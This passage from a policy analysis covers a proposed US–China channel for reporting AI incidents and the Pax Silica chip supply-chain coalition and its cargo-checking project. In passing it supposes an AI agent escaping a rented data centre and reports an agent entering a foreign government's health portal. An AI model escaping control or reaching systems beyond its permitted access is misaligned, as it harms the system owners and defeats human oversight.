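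American accusations of copying add to the distrust. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to train their own models on the output of American ones, a practice called *distillation*. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless. If one of those companies' models caused an accident, a full report might have to explain how the company trained it, which could provide evidence against the company. American developers may also fear that details of their own incidents would help Chinese firms copy their models.

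The negotiators left chip export controls out of the September talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This probably made it easier to agree on a channel, but the controls will still affect what China is willing to report. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. If a Chinese company's AI agent escaped from a rented data centre in Malaysia, an honest report would reveal where the company was getting its computing power, which American officials could then cut off. A US promise not to use incident reports to enforce export controls would remove some of this fear, if China believed it.

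Spying makes it harder still to separate accidents from attacks. On 5 December Amar Ujala, an Indian newspaper, relayed a *New York Times* report that hackers suspected of links to China had used an AI tool to break into sensitive systems used by the FBI and CIA. No government will report its own espionage through the channel. If the agreement includes Sisson's category of deliberate attacks, each side will expect from the start that the other will break it. Requiring notices only for accidents would be more realistic.

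Older hotlines between the two countries give some reason for pessimism about an AI channel. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Beijing evidently saw contact as something it could withdraw in protest, so it might also stop using an AI channel when relations were at their worst.

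Military contacts have since increased. A new working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2–3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are working on an agreement to prevent accidents, though disagreements within the US administration have slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An AI channel would be more likely to survive a crisis if its staff already used it for routine messages and regular tests.

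### Exchanges that give little away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined which kinds of joint work would be least dangerous. They considered four risks of cooperation: it could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The table summarises their reasoning.

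| Area | What could go wrong | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Work on chips or in data centres reveals hardware and security systems | Check only claims whose content both sides already know |
| Protocols, including incident standards | One side shapes the rules to suit itself | Write down existing shared knowledge |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner misuses computers or tampers with software | Share general testing software |
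| Evaluation methods | Techniques for bringing out a model's abilities help to improve it | Test for false or biased content |

Bucknall and colleagues judge the first two areas less challenging than the last two. An agreed definition of an AI incident is a protocol, so the governments could start with what the channel most obviously lacks. They would need to agree on which kinds of incident count and who should receive which facts, but they could do this without discussing any real incident. Thurnherr, a co-author of the study, also put definitions in the tier of information that institutes should share by default.

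The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects is riskier. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also favour a modest exchange of technical practices, and would not negotiate over export controls or access to American models. But their proposed subjects include cyber threats and help with making weapons, where tests are among the most likely to involve secrets. Officials could discuss how to document a test and check that it is reliable without sharing the questions or the techniques for bringing out dangerous abilities.

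In a limited Cold War exchange in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides benefited from preventing accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The closest AI equivalent might be a method for shutting down runaway agents, if it worked without access to the model's design.

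The study uses argument to compare risks and does not measure how often joint projects have leaked secrets. It also deals with research, so its favourable view of incident standards doesn't apply to incident reports. A short incident notice would be much safer to send than a log of everything the agent did.

### Other countries

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Associated Press that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Once Washington and Beijing share incidents with each other, other governments may find it harder to justify withholding theirs from allies. Other countries could also adopt the definition of an incident that the two settle on, because their companies and governments use American and Chinese models. The mechanism has only been announced so far, so other countries do not yet have a working example to copy.

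If other countries copy the US–China channel by setting up channels in pairs, the number of channels will grow quickly. The 31 countries behind the September Call, together with the United States and China, would need 528 channels to connect every pair. With a central office that passed on warnings, they would need 33, one for each country.

A channel between two states also leaves out victims in other countries. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, the company was American and the victim was Australian, so nothing in the September texts would have required anyone to tell Australia. If the agent had also entered a Chinese system, China might have received a warning that Australia did not.

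Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, called for "crisis hotlines and incident reporting" between the West and China in a speech in Doha on 5 December, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). Britain is one of Washington's closest intelligence partners and would probably hear about many American incidents anyway. If Britain still wants its own arrangements with China, countries without such a partner have more reason to want them.

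The United States and China disagree about what should come next. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China wants the United Nations to play the central role. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether a channel between two countries was enough to serve as a global framework, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did not answer directly and repeated China's support for the UN, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

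The two governments could help other countries without settling that argument. Each could let the other pass the basic facts of its warnings to any state at risk, much as the IAEA does after a nuclear accident. The sender would probably agree more readily if the notice left out the model's name and how it gained access. But a warning meant for one rival might soon reach dozens of governments, and for some incidents that would be reason enough for the sender not to issue it.

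## Supply-chain cooperation in Pax Silica

The United States and China left chip export controls out of their September talks, but chip supply is the main subject of *Pax Silica*, an American coalition that excludes China. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure AI chips and the minerals, machines, energy and shipping they depend on. Its members have good reason to pool information because each sees a different part of the supply chain, but so far they have mostly agreed on principles.

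### What governments could learn together

The State Department seems to have sought members for what they can supply, judging by the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). Australia has critical minerals, Japan and South Korea make chips, Britain and Israel have niches in chip design, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have energy and money to invest. Each government can ask its own companies what they buy and sell. But companies often don't know who supplies their suppliers, so a government acting alone may be unable to trace a supply chain more than one or two steps abroad.

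If governments compared their plans, they could foresee some shortages. Suppose one refinery makes a gas that chip factories in four countries need. In an emergency it could produce 30 extra tonnes, and each government plans to buy an extra 20. Each plan looks sound on its own, but together they require 80 tonnes.

Pooled records could also reveal that several suppliers depend on the same source. Suppose a country buys a purified metal from three companies, each with a 10% chance of failing to deliver in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%. But if all three get their ore from one mine with a 10% chance of closing that year, the chance is about 10%, a hundred times higher than the country would estimate if it didn't know they shared a mine.

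Licensing offices could use pooled records to catch buyers who split their orders. If a smuggler ordered 400 chips from each of five countries, no single office might find its order remarkable, but with pooled records all five would see that the orders totaled 2,000 chips.

Members could learn something about countries outside the coalition. By adding up their import records, they could work out how much of a mineral they together buy from China. They still wouldn't know how much of it China had in stock, or how readily China would cut them off.

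Pooled records are more sensitive than each member's records alone, though. With a list of the mines and factories that everyone depends on, a hostile supplier could decide where to apply pressure, and a saboteur could choose a target. Members would therefore have to protect the pooled records better than most of them protect their own customs data.

### From seven signatories to about 25

The seven countries that signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025 were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the American think tank ITIF. KBS World's *Pax Silica* reported that the Netherlands and the UAE attended the summit but did not sign. Taiwan was a guest, and India was left out, according to Asia Times. Some accounts count guests as signatories, which is probably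 why they give as many as eleven founders.

Qatar and the UAE had become the eighth and ninth signatories by late January, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). India and Sweden had joined by the spring, but the Netherlands had not, despite repeated American invitations.

Digital Policy Alert counted ten more signatories at a second summit on 25 June. The European Commission signed for the European Union that month, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). The National, an Emirati newspaper, then listed 21 members, including the Netherlands, Germany, Kazakhstan and the Philippines. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August. A different group of 35 countries signed an AI Opportunity Statement at the June summit that favours economic growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

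On 15 November the seven original signatories, plus India, Qatar and the UAE, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them had signed by early December.

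Even with those four, about eleven of the 25 would be missing. They didn't necessarily refuse. The ten signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", so the department may not have invited everyone.

### What the signatories promised

The December declaration, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints in full, contains no promise to exchange supply data or to tell other members about shortages, suspicious buyers or refused licences. Its signatories "understand the importance of coordinating" their policies to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. They also intend to cooperate on investment security and to act against other countries' unfair trade practices "as appropriate". The declaration is not binding, according to AsiaOne.

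The San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today printed in full, mainly describes what members want to protect. It defines sensitive technologies as those that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or illicit transfer would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. It also covers critical infrastructure, such as ports, power systems and the digital platforms that manage freight.

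Members need shared definitions before they can compare records of sensitive shipments. But a customs officer couldn't use this definition to decide whether a particular shipment is sensitive. For that, members would need detailed lists like those of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

The only cooperation the San Francisco signatories promise is through working groups. The State Department has proposed five, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. Some could begin to exchange data, but the declaration gives them no deadline and does not require anyone to contribute. Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, nevertheless presented the declaration as a move toward practical cooperation, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

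The declaration mentions data mainly as something to guard. It lists the unauthorised exposure of data from ports and logistics networks among the harms members want to prevent. This worry is reasonable, but it will make officials more hesitant to share such data unless the working groups first agree on a safe way to do it.

Members also disagree about which sales to stop. An American bill, the MATCH Act, would further restrict ASML from selling some chip-making machines to Chinese customers and from servicing those machines. Congress is adding it to the annual defence bill, and the Netherlands and France strongly oppose it, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). If the Dutch government gave a working group a full list of the machines ASML services in China, American officials could use it to enforce limits that the Dutch reject. The Dutch would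 have less reason to withhold information about smugglers, because both governments want to catch them.

#### The European Union's alerts

The European Union has firmer rules for sharing warnings about chip supplies. Under its Chips Act of 2023, a national authority that learns of a risk of serious disruption must alert the European Commission without undue delay. If the member states then declare a crisis, the Commission can require chip companies to report how much they can produce and what is limiting their production.

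Pax Silica could copy the EU's duty to send an alert about shortages, but it would struggle to copy the power to question companies because it lacks the shared courts and central administration that EU countries have. Sending alerts would take little work in a normal year, as with the duty to warn of a nuclear accident. A government might still delay an alert about its own factories because it feared that customers would rush to buy elsewhere. Since the European rules deal with shortages, they would also do little to help licensing offices find smugglers.

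### Pax Pass

A cargo-checking system planned for Panama is the closest Pax Silica has come to pooling data. Helberg announced it in June as Pax Pass, a service for partners that ship valuable AI goods through the country. In August the State Department invited American organisations to apply for up to $50 million to build a "Silicon Highway" there. The project's description is nearly the same as that of Pax Pass, so the two are apparently the same project.

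The US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026) describes software that would check customs filings, cargo manifests and any invoices shippers provide for inconsistencies. It would then compare the declared goods with X-ray images and photographs, which could reveal, for example, that a crate declared as cooling fans was too dense. Shippers whose goods passed could join a register of trusted companies, and customs officers in participating countries would give them "Fast Lane" treatment. A signed log would record each step of a shipment's journey.

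Faster handling gives shippers a reason to supply accurate data. A company that borrows at 10% a year to buy $100 million of servers pays about $27,000 in interest for each day they sit in customs. An honest company may well accept more checks in advance to avoid a delay of several days.

The fast lane could also help inspectors find smugglers. Suppose 1,000 shipments pass through a port, 10 of them are smuggled, and inspectors have time to open 100. If they choose at random, they will find one of the 10 on average. If 800 legitimate shipments use the fast lane, the inspectors can open half of the remaining 200 and find five on average. But a smuggler could send a few legitimate shipments to earn trusted status and then smuggle goods through the fast lane, so inspectors would still need to open some of its cargo at random.

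#### Whether it is running

Pax Pass doesn't appear to be running yet. The State Department planned to start the project on 30 September, but Bureaucracy Times had not verified any award recipient as of 17 November, according to its article *Inside the Proposed $50 Million Silicon Highway* (2026). The article adds that the government's grants website listed the expected funding as $0, though this doesn't prove the money was missing.

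A private system with some of the same functions already exists in Panama. The American company BigBear.ai and a Panamanian partner announced it in August 2025, months before Pax Silica began. When a prospective applicant asked whether the new project would build on it, the State Department replied only that the platform should work with the many systems that shippers and customs offices already use.

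Most members will have to wait even if the pilot goes well. In the US State Department's *Questions and Answers* (2026), officials expected to choose the next countries about 12 months into the project, provided the pilot in Panama succeeded. If the project starts on schedule, that would be autumn 2027.

Helberg said that Panama was chosen because of its interest in the programme and his visit there in May, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). About 3% of the world's maritime trade passes through its canal. Washington also wants to stop buyers in China from getting advanced chips through third countries (Malay Mail, 2026). Panama is an odd place to test that, because advanced chips often travel by air and the man whom American authorities arrested in October had allegedly used paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. The project could cover 21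 countries and economies, including Singapore but not Malaysia. The pilot could show whether the software works even if it catches few smuggled chips.

#### Who would see the data

An American organisation would build the platform, and the State Department would approve each stage and every foreign participant. Customs, tax and port authorities in participating countries would receive the software's findings. The State Department's call for applications does not specify which country could see which records, or whether American officials could see them all. A government wary of Washington might insist on a method that reveals only matching entries, such as private set intersection.

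The platform's builder might also have a stake in its results. One prospective applicant asked what would happen if a company that helped run the system also shipped goods through it, since the company could gain from how the software scored its rivals' cargo. The State Department requires applicants to disclose such conflicts and will write any safeguards into the award. Bureaucracy Times found no complete public rules on how a shipper could correct or appeal a mistaken result.

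### Why governments have joined

Pax Silica may have grown because, like a successful club, it offers benefits that outsiders can't get. Members can get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, according to the Atlantic Council. Members have also said they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

The UAE seems to have benefited most clearly. It joined in January, and in April it held the first meeting of a working group with the United States on speeding up AI development, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). But the two countries had announced a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025, before Pax Silica existed, so the UAE may have joined because it already had close ties with the United States. India, Singapore and the UAE may also have valued the status of membership.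 An American export rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration later withdrew, had put all three in a second tier of countries that would stay at least a generation behind in AI.

The main benefit the Philippines hopes to gain from Pax Silica is a 1,620-hectare technology hub, where factories could process nickel and other minerals into materials for chips. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. called Pax Silica "our best opportunity to be part of the global discussion on AI", but said there was no deal yet, according to Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026). The Philippine Congress also has to hold hearings on the project, according to Daily Tribune's *Pax Silica hub to go through Congress* (2026).

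Non-members can receive these benefits, and members aren't guaranteed them. The cargo project can include countries that the State Department considers only potential partners, and its list includes Taiwan, which had not signed by the spring. In June, the month of the second summit, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off access to its newest models for all foreign nationals, including citizens of other Pax Silica countries.

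Governments may instead have joined because of American pressure. The draft letter telling 35 governments to choose between American and Chinese coalitions would be pressure if the State Department sent it. But countries founded China's WAICO only in July, after most Pax Silica members had signed, so having to choose between the two probably explains little of the early growth. The Netherlands was also able to stay out for months.

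After the Netherlands joined, it gained no visible protection from American demands. European governments are now trying to depend less on both the United States and China. In early December the French and Dutch leaders announced that eight large companies would work together on chips and AI. At the same conference Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, complained that both countries had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

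The simplest explanation for the rapid growth is that signing required governments to give up almost nothing. A signature that raises a government's chance of winning a $1 billion project by one percentage point is worth $10 million to that government. Signing can still create political problems. In the Philippines, student groups fear that Pax Silica will draw the country further into the rivalry between Washington and Beijing, and Indigenous groups fear that the hub will displace Aeta communities.

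The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of whether members would share sensitive information. A working group could test this better by asking members for a monthly list of refused chip buyers and seeing who sends one. The San Francisco ten could start without the rest, and admit other members once they were willing to send lists too.

### A closed group?

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, asked about the San Francisco Declaration, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. The State Department had already answered this kind of criticism when it launched Pax Silica, calling it "a positive-sum partnership" that was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY.

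The coalition has grown beyond seven members, and neither declaration bars members from trading with China. But the State Department wants the Panama system to be an alternative to the logistics platforms of "strategic competitors", and members hope to depend less on Chinese suppliers. China therefore has some reason to see Pax Silica as directed against it.

Pax Silica is also hierarchical. The analysis *Pax Silica*, from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, distinguishes members from guests such as Taiwan and Canada. It argues that Europe has weakened its bargaining position by failing to agree on a common chip policy. The Atlantic Council says that foreign companies appear unable to join the consortia that will export packages of American AI, although some in the industry had recommended letting trusted ones take part.

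A leader can help a young coalition. The United States is offering to pay for the Panama pilot, which perhaps no other member would have done alone. But partners will have little reason to keep supplying good data if the United States sees everyone's records and they see only their own.

The Atlantic Council warned in the spring that members still depended on non-members for critical minerals, because Australia and India couldn't supply enough. Kazakhstan and the Philippines have since joined, which may help. Until more mineral producers and refiners take part, pooled records would trace finished chips better than the materials they are made from, and members fear depending on China most for those materials.
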